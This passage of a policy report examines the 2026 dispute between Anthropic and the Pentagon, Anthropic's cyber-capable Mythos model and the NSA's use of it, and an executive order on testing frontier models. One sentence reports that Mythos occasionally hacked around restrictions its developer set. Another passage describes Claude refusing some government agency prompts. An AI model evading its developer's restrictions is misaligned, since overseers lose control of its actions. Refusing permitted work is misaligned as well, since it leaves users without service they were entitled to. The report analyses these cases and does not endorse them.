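The Pentagon's argument from democracy is that voters can replace a president and Congress can change what the military may lawfully do, but neither can remove the head of an AI company. If each supplier could add its own prohibitions, the limits on American military power would partly depend on which company had won a contract. Michael said that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had offered to consider exceptions to their two limits, but that officials would have had to call the company in real time to ask for one. Anthropic may have meant the offer as flexibility, but a commander would see it as having to ask a company's permission in the middle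 of an operation.

Another argument, which doesn't depend on who ought to decide, is that soldiers need to know a system will work when they use it. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, Thayer (2026) argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty created when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful military uses.

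The Pentagon at first argued that Anthropic might shut off or alter Claude remotely during a military operation, as Michael said in a declaration of 17 March. The evidence in Lin's court showed that Anthropic has no kill switch for an installed model and can change Claude only by supplying a new version for the department to install. Government lawyers later said that real-time access was not the department's "true concern" and argued instead that Anthropic might tamper with a future version before delivery.

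However, a supplier can stop a model from doing something without a switch, by training it to refuse. The D.C. Circuit relied on this point. Katsas wrote that restrictions trained into Claude had already kept it from doing tasks that government users requested, and that a "critical defense system" might therefore "fail to engage". Such refusals had happened in 2025 at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, where the ordinary commercial version of Claude turned down some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. The episode shows that refusals can interfere with an agency's work, but it is weak evidence of sabotage, or even of how Claude Gov would behave.

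The Pentagon has some protection because it and its cloud suppliers test each new Claude model on the kinds of task they plan to use it for, and the department decides when to install it. Government lawyers offered Lin no evidence that these tests would miss deliberate tampering. The tests could still miss a refusal that occurs only in a situation nobody thought to try, and war produces many such situations. But this is true of any company's model, and Lin noted that the government had conceded Claude was no riskier than other AI systems whose workings are hard to inspect. The reliability argument is therefore a good reason to test every supplier's models thoroughly, but a poor one for singling out Anthropic.

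### Anthropic's case and the civil-liberties objection

Anthropic's position was that a company may decline to sell its product for a particular use, and that the customer may then buy from someone else. Hegseth told Amodei that he had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns. Within hours of the ban, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply AI to the Pentagon. If the department could replace Anthropic so easily, it had little need to punish the company.

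Anthropic estimated that, if the courts let all the measures stand, it would lose 50% to 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related customers, and several billion dollars of its total revenue in 2026. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company with worries about the ban. The worst of this did not happen, and the D.C. Circuit majority noted that Anthropic's valuation had reportedly risen above $900 billion. The valuation is weak evidence of what the ban would have done if it had taken full effect, because Lin had blocked most of it within a month.

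Anthropic told the D.C. Circuit that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* (Varona, 2026). Of Anthropic's arguments, this one matters most for voluntary cooperation. A company can refuse a contract, but its agreement is less voluntary if it knows that the government will respond to a refusal by trying to drive away its other customers. Anthropic had some recourse, since Lin's ruling removed the broadest penalties. It could also afford to fight two federal cases at once, which a smaller supplier might not be able to do.

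Civil-liberties groups supported Anthropic on free-speech and privacy grounds. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression and the Cato Institute joined a brief on free speech, along with groups that seldom agree on other issues. The American Civil Liberties Union and the Center for Democracy & Technology filed a privacy brief on AI and domestic surveillance (ACLU and CDT, 2026).

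Terms that allow "all lawful uses" protect privacy only as well as the law does, and the law on bulk data is old and has many gaps. For example, US agencies have bought Americans' location records from commercial data brokers without a warrant. A promise to obey the law doesn't rule out feeding such records to a model.

But Anthropic's contract was also a fragile protection. The company could have changed its terms at any time, and the Pentagon could turn to a supplier with different ones. The Pentagon is right that elected officials should set the limits on surveillance, and the civil-liberties groups have good reason to think that existing law doesn't set them well. Both points favor action by Congress, which could regulate what agencies do with AI whichever company supplies it.

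### What Memorandum 11 changed

On 3 June 2026 the Pentagon reaffirmed its designation of Anthropic, according to *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation* (Foretek, 2026). National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 followed two days later and set general rules for AI in national-security agencies. It calls for partnerships with industry and for agencies to use several suppliers, and it bars suppliers from disabling or altering a system without approval.

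Having several suppliers addresses the Pentagon's problem more directly than a blacklist does. If one company refuses a task, the Pentagon can give the task to another without having to show that anyone is a saboteur. However, testing and maintaining each model takes extra work. Having several suppliers also weakens any company that wants to hold out for limits, because the company knows a competitor can replace it.

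The rule against disabling or altering systems would have changed little for Claude Gov, because Anthropic could not access it. The rule matters more for models that run in a supplier's cloud, as OpenAI's do, because having to get approval could limit the supplier's freedom to update its safeguards. When outside testers find a jailbreak, a company may want to fix its safeguards the same day, and waiting for approval would leave the weakness open for longer.

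A ban on switching off a system in use also does little to resolve the original dispute, because Anthropic wanted to set limits before delivery, in a contract that both sides could read and the Pentagon could reject.

### What happened to security testing

The ban disrupted some of the government's technical work with Anthropic. In early March the National Nuclear Security Administration, which had helped the company build its nuclear classifier, told its teams to pause work that used Anthropic's models and sent the company stop-work orders. It is unclear whether this affected the classifier. Offices in the Commerce Department also removed Anthropic's products from their systems. Lin's injunction of 26 March, about four weeks after the ban, removed the legal basis for these steps.

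CAISI, which is part of the Commerce Department, kept testing Anthropic's models during the court fight. Anthropic briefed senior officials at several agencies about its new Mythos model before giving outsiders access in April. The NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, began using Mythos despite the designation. Lin took these dealings as evidence that the government did not really regard Anthropic as a saboteur.

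Testing probably continued partly because the two sides in a test want different things from the two sides in a sale. CAISI needed to know what Anthropic's models could do, especially if the company was untrustworthy. It had no reason to care whether Anthropic would allow Claude to control a weapon. The Pentagon's own testing was more vulnerable to the dispute, because the Pentagon tested Claude models in order to install them. Once it had excluded Claude, it had much less reason to continue testing.

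The dispute may also have made companies more careful about what they tell the government. Testers depend on developers to be frank about where a model fails and what harm it could do. In November a Trump-aligned think tank urged the D.C. Circuit not to rehear the case and pointed to Anthropic's own warnings about the dangers of frontier models (Foretek, 2026, *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*). Earlier, 38 employees of major AI companies had told Lin that the government's actions threatened to chill professional debate among the people who best understand the technology. There is no public evidence that a company has withheld a finding from CAISI for this reason, but a company that did so would probably not announce it.

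## The NSA's use of Mythos through Project Glasswing

While the Pentagon was defending its ban on Anthropic in court, the NSA, a Pentagon agency, began using Mythos Preview, the company's most powerful model. At that point Anthropic, not the government, restricted access to the model, giving it only to organisations it selected.

### Why Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it did not plan to release the model generally. The company attributed the model's hacking ability to its general skill at coding and reasoning. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that in a few weeks the model found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in a line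 of code in video software that automated testing tools had run five million times without detecting the flaw.

The company worried more about what the model could do with the flaws. An attacker needs an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a flaw, and a serious break-in often needs several in a row. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that their greatest concern was that Mythos Preview could both build the parts of an attack and combine them into a complete one. In Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, the model linked several flaws to get from an ordinary user's account to full control of the machine.

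Understanding AI's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release* gives a second reason, which is that the model had occasionally hacked its way around restrictions Anthropic had placed on it, although the company said this happened less often than with earlier models. Anthropic had also tried the model with a very small group of outsiders first. Logan Graham, the head of Anthropic's red team, said in Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) that their feedback was "overwhelmingly clear".

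Anthropic said in May that no company had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of a model like Mythos. A defender and an attacker may both ask a model to find the flaws in a web server, and a classifier can't easily distinguish their requests. Anthropic therefore gave Mythos to selected defenders so that they could fix their software before other developers built a similar model. In June, it expected those developers to take 6 to 12 months.

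Some officials thought Anthropic was exaggerating. One accused it of "fear tactics" meant to win friends in government, according to Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist*. Anthropic gained attention and influence from its warnings, but outside results support its main claim. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Anthropic's previous best model. In UK AISI's tests, Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both simulated network attacks.

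The model rated many flaws as more serious than they were. Anthropic's update of 22 May, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), covers 1,752 flaws in open-source software that the model had rated high or critical and that people, mostly at outside security firms, had then checked. About 91% were real, but only 1,094 (62%) were as serious as the model had estimated.

### Who got access

Anthropic chose the members of Project Glasswing. At launch it named 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It offered them up to $100 million in free use.

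Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced a second group of members on 2 June and set out a more explicit standard for choosing them. Each member had to have code that could cause catastrophic harm if attacked successfully. Anthropic estimated that, for most members, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. New members also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before they got the model. They came from more than 15 countries and added industries such as power, water and health care.

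Press reports give conflicting figures for the programme's size, partly because they count different things. Axios' *Scoop* on the NSA's access reported around 40 members in April, apparently including the named partners that Anthropic had counted separately. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* gave a total of roughly 150 after the June expansion, but Anthropic had announced 150 new members in addition to the first 50. Fortune (2026) reported about 200 members, which fits Anthropic's account.

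| Date in 2026 | Published count | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | 11 named partners and over 40 others | Members at launch | Anthropic |
| April, after launch | Around 40 | All members, named and unnamed | Axios |
| 22 May | About 50 | All partners | Anthropic |
| 2 June | About 150 | New members only | Anthropic |
| Early June | About 200 | All firms with access | Fortune |

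On 9 June Anthropic released Mythos 5 to vetted partners who already had Mythos Preview, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*. To reach more defenders without giving them the model itself, Anthropic let business customers have Mythos 5 scan their own code from 21 August. These customers received only a list of flaws and suggested fixes, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). In October the company began moving Glasswing's members into a broader programme for verified security professionals.

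### The White House's objection to a larger group

Anthropic had wanted to expand access to Mythos sooner. On 29 April, The Wall Street Journal reported that the White House opposed the company's plan, according to The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026). The plan would have added about 70 organisations, for a total of about 120. An unnamed administration official confirmed the opposition to Bloomberg, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*.

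Officials blocked wider access to Mythos partly because they feared misuse, since each new member has staff who could abuse the model and accounts that a hacker could steal. They also worried that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve more companies without slowing the government's own work. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, was among those who believed that Anthropic had less computing capacity than its competitors, according to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*. Anthropic had signed deals with Amazon, Google and Broadcom, but the new capacity would take time to arrive.

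An Anthropic spokesperson replied in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) that "compute is not a constraint" and that the company was having "collaborative conversations" with the government about bringing in more organisations. The spokesperson rejected one of the officials' reasons but did not deny that they had objected.

Neither side published figures that would settle the argument about computing power. If new members used the model as heavily as the first 50, expanding to 120 members would multiply demand by 2.4. Anthropic knew its capacity better than the White House did, but it had a commercial reason to say it could serve everyone.

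The misuse argument is stronger, and it is close to Anthropic's own reason for limiting access. However, excluding organisations also carries a risk, because a water utility or hospital supplier without the model may leave flaws in place that an attacker with a similar model will soon find. The right size for the group therefore depends on how well new members can protect their access and how soon other models match Mythos. Officials might have had secret intelligence about both, but none of the reports mentions any.

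The objection seems to have delayed the expansion without stopping it. Anthropic still had about 50 partners on 22 May. Eleven days later it announced 150 more, about twice as many as it had reportedly proposed in April, and said it had spent several weeks working with its partners, the security industry and the government. It's unclear whether officials had changed their minds about computing power, approved a different list of members or become more comfortable with the plan. There is also no sign of a legal order. Anthropic was formally free to ignore the White House, but it was fighting the Pentagon in court and hoping to sell Mythos to other departments.

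### How the NSA got in

Two unnamed sources told Axios in April that the NSA was using Mythos Preview. One said the agency was among the Project Glasswing members Anthropic had not named, and one said other parts of the Pentagon were also using the model. The NSA did not respond to questions, and Anthropic and the Pentagon declined to comment. British intelligence, by contrast, said it had access through UK AISI.

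The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk was in force at the time. The department's 180-day deadline for removing the company's products doesn't explain why the NSA began using a new Claude model, though it might explain why an office kept using an older one. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops* reported that the NSA's supply was exempt from the ban, and Defense One wrote that the agency had obtained "carveouts". Neither the Pentagon nor Anthropic appears to have published an exemption, so outsiders can't tell who approved it or what it allows.

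Other federal agencies also wanted to use Mythos and asked the White House budget office whether they could. The office replied that it was looking into the matter. The Energy and Treasury departments help protect the electricity grid and the financial system, and most of the Pentagon's objections to Anthropic's terms were unrelated to that work. One official told Axios that "there's progress with the White House" but none with the Pentagon. Amodei met the White House chief of staff and the Treasury Secretary in April, and both sides called the meeting productive.

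Axios' *Scoop* (21 April 2026) reported that CISA, the government's main civilian cyber-defence agency, did not have Mythos Preview, although Anthropic had briefed it on the model's abilities. CAISI was reportedly testing the model by then. CISA helps to defend civilian agencies and critical infrastructure and does not hack foreign networks. The NSA, which got the model first, both defends networks and hacks foreign ones.

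### What the agency does with the model

The NSA has said very little on the record about Mythos. When its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, asked for access to all models, he did not say which ones the agency already used. Almost all of the more specific information comes from anonymous sources.

The NSA's best-supported use of Mythos is testing American networks. An unnamed US official told the Associated Press that Anthropic and US intelligence agencies had tested sensitive government systems through Project Glasswing, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Found Vulnerabilities in Classified US Government Systems, Official Says*. In August, current and former officials told The New York Times that the NSA was using Mythos to test the defences of US military networks. These accounts agree, and other Glasswing members mostly use the model the same way.

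The evidence that the agency uses Mythos to attack is weaker. In early June, the Financial Times reported that the NSA was using the model for offensive cyber operations, citing people familiar with the arrangement. TechRepublic's *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning* describes a more gradual process in which the NSA began with its own systems, moved on to looking for flaws in Microsoft's, and then started to explore offensive uses. One person told the Financial Times that the model would be useful for getting into networks in countries such as China and Iran, which is a prediction rather than a report of an attack.

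The officials who spoke to The New York Times two months later were also more cautious. They said the NSA was evaluating how well Mythos could find weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks, and described the agency's use of the model as experimental. Studying a foreign network for weaknesses is a step towards breaking into it, but an agency may take that step only to learn what the model can do. Public evidence supports the claim that the NSA has explored Mythos as a weapon, but does not establish that the agency has used it in a live attack.

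The Financial Times also reported that about half a dozen Anthropic engineers were working inside the NSA. TechSpot's *Anthropic is blacklisted by the Pentagon and being used by the NSA* says their job was to guide the agency's use of Mythos and adapt the model for particular tasks. Tom's Hardware's *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims* reports that the newspaper's sources did not know whether the engineers helped with active operations. The NSA would neither confirm nor deny the report, and Anthropic did not comment.

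Hacking foreign networks would not break either of the limits that Anthropic had defended against the Pentagon, and the company's military terms already allowed it. Such hacking is harder to reconcile with Project Glasswing's stated purpose of using the model for defence. The NSA may have had a separate agreement for offensive work, but no one has published one.

### The claim about "almost all of our classified systems"

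Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said at a Senate Banking Committee hearing on 11 June that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours rather than weeks. He named as his source General Joshua Rudd, who leads both the NSA and US Cyber Command, the military's hacking force. Warner was arguing that the government should require testing of advanced models before release, so he had a reason to choose a striking example.

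The Economist's *Australia locked out of Anthropic’s most advanced AI models* quoted Warner without qualification. Social media users then turned the quotation into a story that Mythos had breached the NSA from outside. Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened* reports that Shashank Joshi, who wrote the Economist article, said it would be a mistake to read the claim literally and that he should have added caveats. He thought the result must have depended on other tools and "very particular conditions".

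Joshi later added that a US official had told him Warner misunderstood Rudd, and that the work was red-teaming to test the security of internal networks. On 23 June an official told the Associated Press that Mythos had identified certain flaws within hours but had not necessarily exploited them in that time. Both officials were anonymous and may have been the same person.

The test was authorised, which disproves the social-media story but not Warner's statement, because a red team can break into a system with permission. The distinction between finding and exploiting a flaw matters more, because if Mythos only found flaws within hours, then "broke into" was wrong, or at least the speed was. Neither official said how many systems the test covered, so Warner's "almost all" remains unsupported but not disproved. He also said "our" classified systems, which could mean the whole government's,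 not just the NSA's. Rudd has not publicly given his own version.

Other tests show that the speed is plausible. Anthropic's researchers gave Mythos recently disclosed flaws in Windows and Firefox to see how quickly it could turn public fixes into exploits. Axios reported in *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) that Mythos produced its first working demonstration against the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, in 31 minutes. It crashed the system with 18 of the 21 kernel flaws and built eight distinct exploits, the slowest in about 5.7 hours.

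That task was easier in one respect, because the published fixes showed the model where to look. A classified network is also more than a single piece of software, and it usually has no connection to the public internet, so an outside attacker must find a way in before exploiting a flaw inside. An authorised red team may start with an account on the network, copies of the software or a description of how the network's parts fit together. If the NSA's testers had all of these, a result within hours would be strong evidence about the weaknesses inside the network but much weaker evidence about a foreign spy's chances of reaching them.

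It would also help to know how long the NSA's human experts take to break into the same systems. IANS Research's *Mythos Finds Security Flaws on Govt Systems, Experts Warn Against Hype* (2026) notes that government networks often contain old or custom-built software that is hard to update. Skilled people might break into some of this software in a day. Without that comparison, "hours" could reflect an extraordinary model or very weak defences, and probably reflects some of both.

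Mythos probably did find real flaws quickly in some highly sensitive US systems. The model was probably Mythos Preview, since Anthropic released Mythos 5 only two days before Warner spoke. But the claim that it broke into nearly all classified systems in hours rests on one senator's account of a private conversation, and the only officials known to have commented since have contradicted or weakened it. The claim is therefore not a reliable measure of what the model can do.

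### Tester, defender and attacker

The NSA has good reasons to combine these roles. A red team has to work like an attacker, and people who break into foreign networks know which weaknesses matter in practice. Defense One's *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves* reports that the agency's cybersecurity directorate works on both intelligence collection and defence. Rudd has set up a joint task force of the NSA and Cyber Command to work out how to run AI models safely on the most secret networks. The Decoder's *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top-secret networks* reported that the NSA's AI Security Center provides most of the expertise and a Cyber Command officer leads the effort.

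The NSA's defensive and offensive roles conflict when it finds a flaw in software that both Americans and their adversaries use. If Mythos finds a new flaw in Windows, the agency should tell Microsoft as part of its defensive role, so that the company can protect every customer. But it may prefer to keep the flaw secret and use it against a Chinese ministry, which leaves American hospitals and banks exposed to anyone else who discovers it. US agencies already decide which flaws to disclose through an interagency review called the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. A model that finds thousands of flaws could give that review far more cases than it was designed to handle.

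Project Glasswing makes it less useful for the NSA to keep software flaws secret. Microsoft also has Mythos and may find a flaw the NSA is keeping secret in Microsoft's code, which it would then fix for everyone, including the Chinese ministry. Each software company that joins the programme makes it more likely that one of the NSA's secret flaws will be fixed. The NSA's offensive teams therefore have a reason to want few companies in the programme, while its defensive teams should want many. There is no evidence that this influenced the White House's objection in April, but it means the NSA has a stake in the answer when it advises on who should have the model.

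For now, developers repair flaws slowly enough to give an attacker plenty of time to use them. By 22 May Anthropic had told open-source developers about 530 serious flaws, and they had fixed 75. Many of the reports were recent, and some developers had asked the company to slow down because they couldn't keep up. A government hacker with Mythos could benefit from a flaw even if the developers knew about it, because it remains usable until they fix it and their users install the update.

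The NSA's testing role also depends on companies trusting the agency. If it can use what a company tells it about a model to attack foreign networks, the company may share less, particularly if it has customers in the countries targeted. The agency's judgement could also suffer, because its director decides which models count as covered frontier models, and those are the models his hackers would most like to have.

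## The 2026 executive order and the NSA's classified benchmark

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, gave the NSA's director the power to label models. CAISI was already testing unreleased models under agreements with five developers. The order created a separate process and put security agencies in charge of it. That process starts with a classified test of a model's hacking ability and gives the government a say in who uses a powerful model first.

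### How 90 days became 30

Mythos Preview had convinced many officials that they needed to see such models early. But Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* reported that spy agencies and the Commerce Department disagreed about who should test them. Representative Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said it would be "insane" for intelligence agencies not to have early access, though he wanted the Commerce Department to have a role too.

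Trump planned to sign the order on 21 May. According to *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026), the White House called off the signing about three hours beforehand, when some of the invited executives were already flying to Washington. Trump said he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China. David Sacks, who had recently left as the president's AI adviser, had phoned Trump that morning without telling White House staff.

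Officials had briefed Sacks earlier in the week, and he had indicated that he could accept the order, though he wanted a shorter review. Mint's *Musk, Zuckerberg and Sacks called Trump* reports his later objections. He argued that companies would feel compelled to seek clearance because they feared the consequences of going ahead without it, that reviews could delay small updates, and that a later president could use the system as a weapon. Officials replied that the order did not cover small updates and would not bind a later president.

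The reply about later presidents addresses only part of the objection. A new president could replace the order in a day, but it takes much longer to build a classified test, train people to run it and get companies used to handing over their models. Sacks also had good reason to expect pressure on companies, because a few weeks earlier the White House seems to have delayed the expansion of Project Glasswing without any legal order.

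Accounts conflict over who else influenced Trump. The Washington Post reported that Elon Musk and Meta's head, Mark Zuckerberg, also called him before he decided. Gulf News' *Who killed Trump's AI order?* reports that Musk and Meta both said the conversations came afterwards. The Decoder's *Trump pulls AI safety order after last-minute calls* reports that OpenAI's Chris Lehane broadly supported the draft, while other companies wanted to cut the government's early access from 90 days to 14. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reportedly wanted Trump to sign. Steve Bannon and more than 60 other figures on the Trump-supporting right had urged the president to go further and make testing mandatory.

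Trump signed the order 12 days after the cancelled ceremony. The text was nearly identical to the leaked draft (Pompilio, 2026, *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*), but the 90-day period had been shortened to 30 days. According to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*, Sacks called the change a "game changer" because companies could now take part without delaying their releases.

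A long review puts companies that take part at a disadvantage, because they release their models later than companies that don't. It would also have kept more models waiting. Frazier and Rozenshtein cite a recent period in which companies released six models in three months. At that rate, the government would be reviewing about six models at any time if each review took 90 days, and about two if each took 30.

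There seems to be no published technical reason for choosing 30 days, which looks like a compromise between the 90 that officials had drafted and the 14 that some companies wanted. Jones Walker, a law firm, takes the cut from 90 days as a sign that officials saw the review as a burden on competitiveness and not as a safeguard, because otherwise they would have been giving up two-thirds of the safety. That goes too far, because testers can probably run a hacking benchmark in much less than 30 days. The extra weeks would mainly have helped defenders to fix the flaws a model finds, and testers to study its safeguards. But both tasks are slow. By late May, open-source developers had fixed only a small share of the serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them, and UK AISI had spent a whole summer on OpenAI's biological safeguards.

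### What the order sets up

Section 3 of the order, as printed in the Federal Register, gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to develop a classified test of hacking ability and to design a voluntary framework for developers. They had to consult NIST, CAISI's parent body. Before deciding which models are covered, the NSA's director must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and, where appropriate, other Pentagon officials, but need not consult NIST.

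Under the framework, a developer can ask whether a model it is building is a covered frontier model. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days and then help choose the "trusted partners" who get the model next. These partners would resemble the members of Project Glasswing, except that the government would have a say in selecting them. In the order, Trump also told CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate, so some partners might come from those groups.

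Under the order, the 30 days come before developers release a model "to other trusted partners", but many news reports get this timing wrong. Breaking Defense described the 30 days as coming before publication, and CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* described the programme as early access before public release. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (2026) points out the mistake. Reports of the cancelled draft also described its 90 days as coming before public release, and may have made the same simplification.

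The difference could be months. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview for selected partners on 7 April and released its first comparable model to the public nine weeks later. If the government had received Mythos Preview 30 days before the partners did, it would have had such a model about three months before the public.

The order also doesn't define a trusted partner, limit how long partners may have exclusive access to a model, or specify when the government's own access ends. Just Security warns that officials and a developer could therefore restrict a model to a small group indefinitely. This is unlikely for most models, because a company that has spent heavily on training one usually wants to sell it widely. It is more plausible for a model like Mythos Preview, which Anthropic did not plan to release generally.

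Section 2(d) adds a Treasury-led clearinghouse for software flaws to coordinate scanning, confirm which flaws are real and set priorities for fixing them. When many organisations scan the same code with similar models, its developers may receive the same report repeatedly, and some had already asked Anthropic to slow down. Frazier and Rozenshtein found it unclear why the Treasury should run the clearinghouse instead of CISA or NIST, and suggested that Bessent's large role in AI policy might explain it.

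Working with the clearinghouse is voluntary, and companies have some reasons for caution. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) says that someone suing a company could subpoena the information the company shared about flaws. A 2015 law protects some of this sharing, but when Trump signed the order, that law was due to expire on 30 September, according to Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026). The NSA also helped to form the clearinghouse. A list of confirmed, unfixed flaws would be valuable to the agency's hackers, and the order does not forbid them to use it.

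### An invented model goes through the process

Suppose a company called Northlake is finishing a closed model, one that people can use only through services the company controls. Northlake plans to give access to 60 security firms and software makers on 1 October and to the public in December.

In August, Northlake's engineers see that the model can link several software flaws into a complete break-in. They suspect it is a covered frontier model but can't check, because the threshold is classified. The company may ask the government or keep quiet.

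It asks, and the NSA runs its benchmark. In this hypothetical example, the benchmark has 100 hacking tasks, and a model is covered if it solves at least 60. Northlake's model solves 58 on average, but by chance alone it would solve 60 or more in nearly 40% of runs. Its score would also depend on the tools and instructions the testers gave it. Northlake would have no right to a second run, and it might not even see its score, because the agencies share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate".

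If the director decides that the model is covered, Northlake can give the government access from 1 September, 30 days before the partners get it. The two sides would first have to agree on terms, because the order calls for protection of the company's secrets and intellectual property but leaves the details open. Agencies might spend the month using the model to look for weaknesses in their own networks. Section 3 does not let them order Northlake to change the model or postpone its launch.

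Officials and Northlake would also review the list of 60 partners together. Officials might want to add an electricity company or remove a firm whose security they distrust. The order requires only that the two sides "collaborate" and doesn't specify who decides if they disagree. It requires nothing further once the partners have the model, and Northlake chooses when to release the model to the public.

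Suppose Northlake declines to take part at all. It pays no fine and can release the model on the dates it planned, but the NSA may still label the model. "You can decline the program. You can't decline the label," wrote Christopher Koopman, the head of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, as Breaking Defense reported. The order does allow this, but the NSA can't run its benchmark on a model it has no way to use. Without Northlake's help, the agency may have to wait until it can use the model as a customer or through a partner, so declining could delay the label but probably not prevent it.

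| Step | Can the developer decline? | What the order leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Asking whether the model is covered | Yes | Where the threshold is |
| Assessment and labelling by the NSA | No, though it can withhold early access | Whether the developer sees the result |
| Government access for up to 30 days | Yes | Detailed terms, and when access ends |
| Choosing trusted partners with the government | Yes | Who qualifies, and who decides in a dispute |
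| Sharing flaws with the clearinghouse | Yes | How agencies may use unfixed flaws |
| Public release | No government step | How long partners have the model first |

### What declining might cost

The label creates no duties for a developer. The order doesn't specify what happens to developers that stay out, and Arnold & Porter think this could leave agencies room to create incentives for taking part. Ropes & Gray expect that companies that don't participate may face informal pressure and damage to their reputations, particularly once their competitors have joined. Ramkumar (2026) reports in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* that industry executives have said bypassing the review would be risky, especially if safety concerns came up afterwards.

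The ban on mandatory licensing in section 3(c) gives Northlake only limited protection, because it covers only section 3 and agencies keep their other legal powers. Just Security argues that the president could not lawfully have created a licensing scheme without a statute, so he gave up little by ruling it out.

Officials therefore could not use section 3 to make Northlake get permission to launch its model. But the Pentagon might try to make participation a condition of a contract, and the Commerce Department could require a licence before foreigners used the model. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the department used its export-control powers against two Anthropic models. A company can't defeat such a restriction by arguing that the order called early access voluntary.

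### The August framework

The agencies' 60-day deadline was 1 August. Two days later, an official confirmed that they had finished the framework but did not describe its contents, CBS News reported. The White House would not disclose who had seen it or when companies would begin to use it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). It also kept the testing metrics secret (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*).

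On 4 August officials discussed the rules with staff from Meta, Anthropic, Google, Nvidia and OpenAI. Most public information about the rules comes from anonymous accounts of that meeting. People familiar with the rules told The Wall Street Journal that they applied only to closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking ability. In Ramkumar's words, the makers of such models "would have to voluntarily submit" them, which leaves it unclear whether submission was mandatory. The rules seemed likely to affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but perhaps not Meta or Musk's SpaceX.

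Companies and officials could disagree about what "state of the art" means. If the threshold rises with the best models, a model covered today will no longer be covered when better ones appear, even if it is just as useful to a hacker. If the threshold stays fixed, it will eventually cover most new models, including many that add little danger. The published accounts don't show which kind of threshold the NSA uses.

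The best-known rule excludes open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, from testing. CNA's *Trump advisers tell AI firms they will not safety-test open-weight models* reported that officials told the companies about the exclusion. The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* reported that it applies to Chinese open models as well as American ones. The order itself does not distinguish between open and closed models.

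The exclusion probably changes little for Chinese models. Chinese companies are unlikely to give the NSA unreleased models, and US agencies can download and test the models after release, as CAISI has done. The exclusion is harder to justify for American models. If testers find a serious problem in a closed model after its release, the company can change the model or cut off its users, but nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, and users can remove its safeguards. Testing before release is therefore more valuable for an open model than for an equally capable closed one.

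The likely explanation is industrial policy. On the day of the meeting, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said he wanted American open-source AI to become the world's preferred choice, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026). He argued that formal regulation would strangle development and be out of date within 48 hours. He preferred a "flexible, adaptable structure" in which companies and the government exchange information and respond quickly to problems.

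The Straits Times reported that several Chinese open models had come to rival the leading American systems, which makes exempting open models more consequential. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had asked for mandatory reviews of both open and closed models. On 4 August, five Democratic senators asked Trump to work with Congress on a law to make testing permanent for the most advanced American models. They objected to "opaque, case-by-case restrictions" on American models while Chinese alternatives looked cheaper and more predictable.

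### Whether companies have taken part

When the NSA's Tim Kosiba asked for access to "all the models" on 27 August, he mentioned many conversations with frontier developers but did not say whether any developer had provided an unreleased model. Defense One noted that his remarks did not establish that the early-access programme was fully operating.

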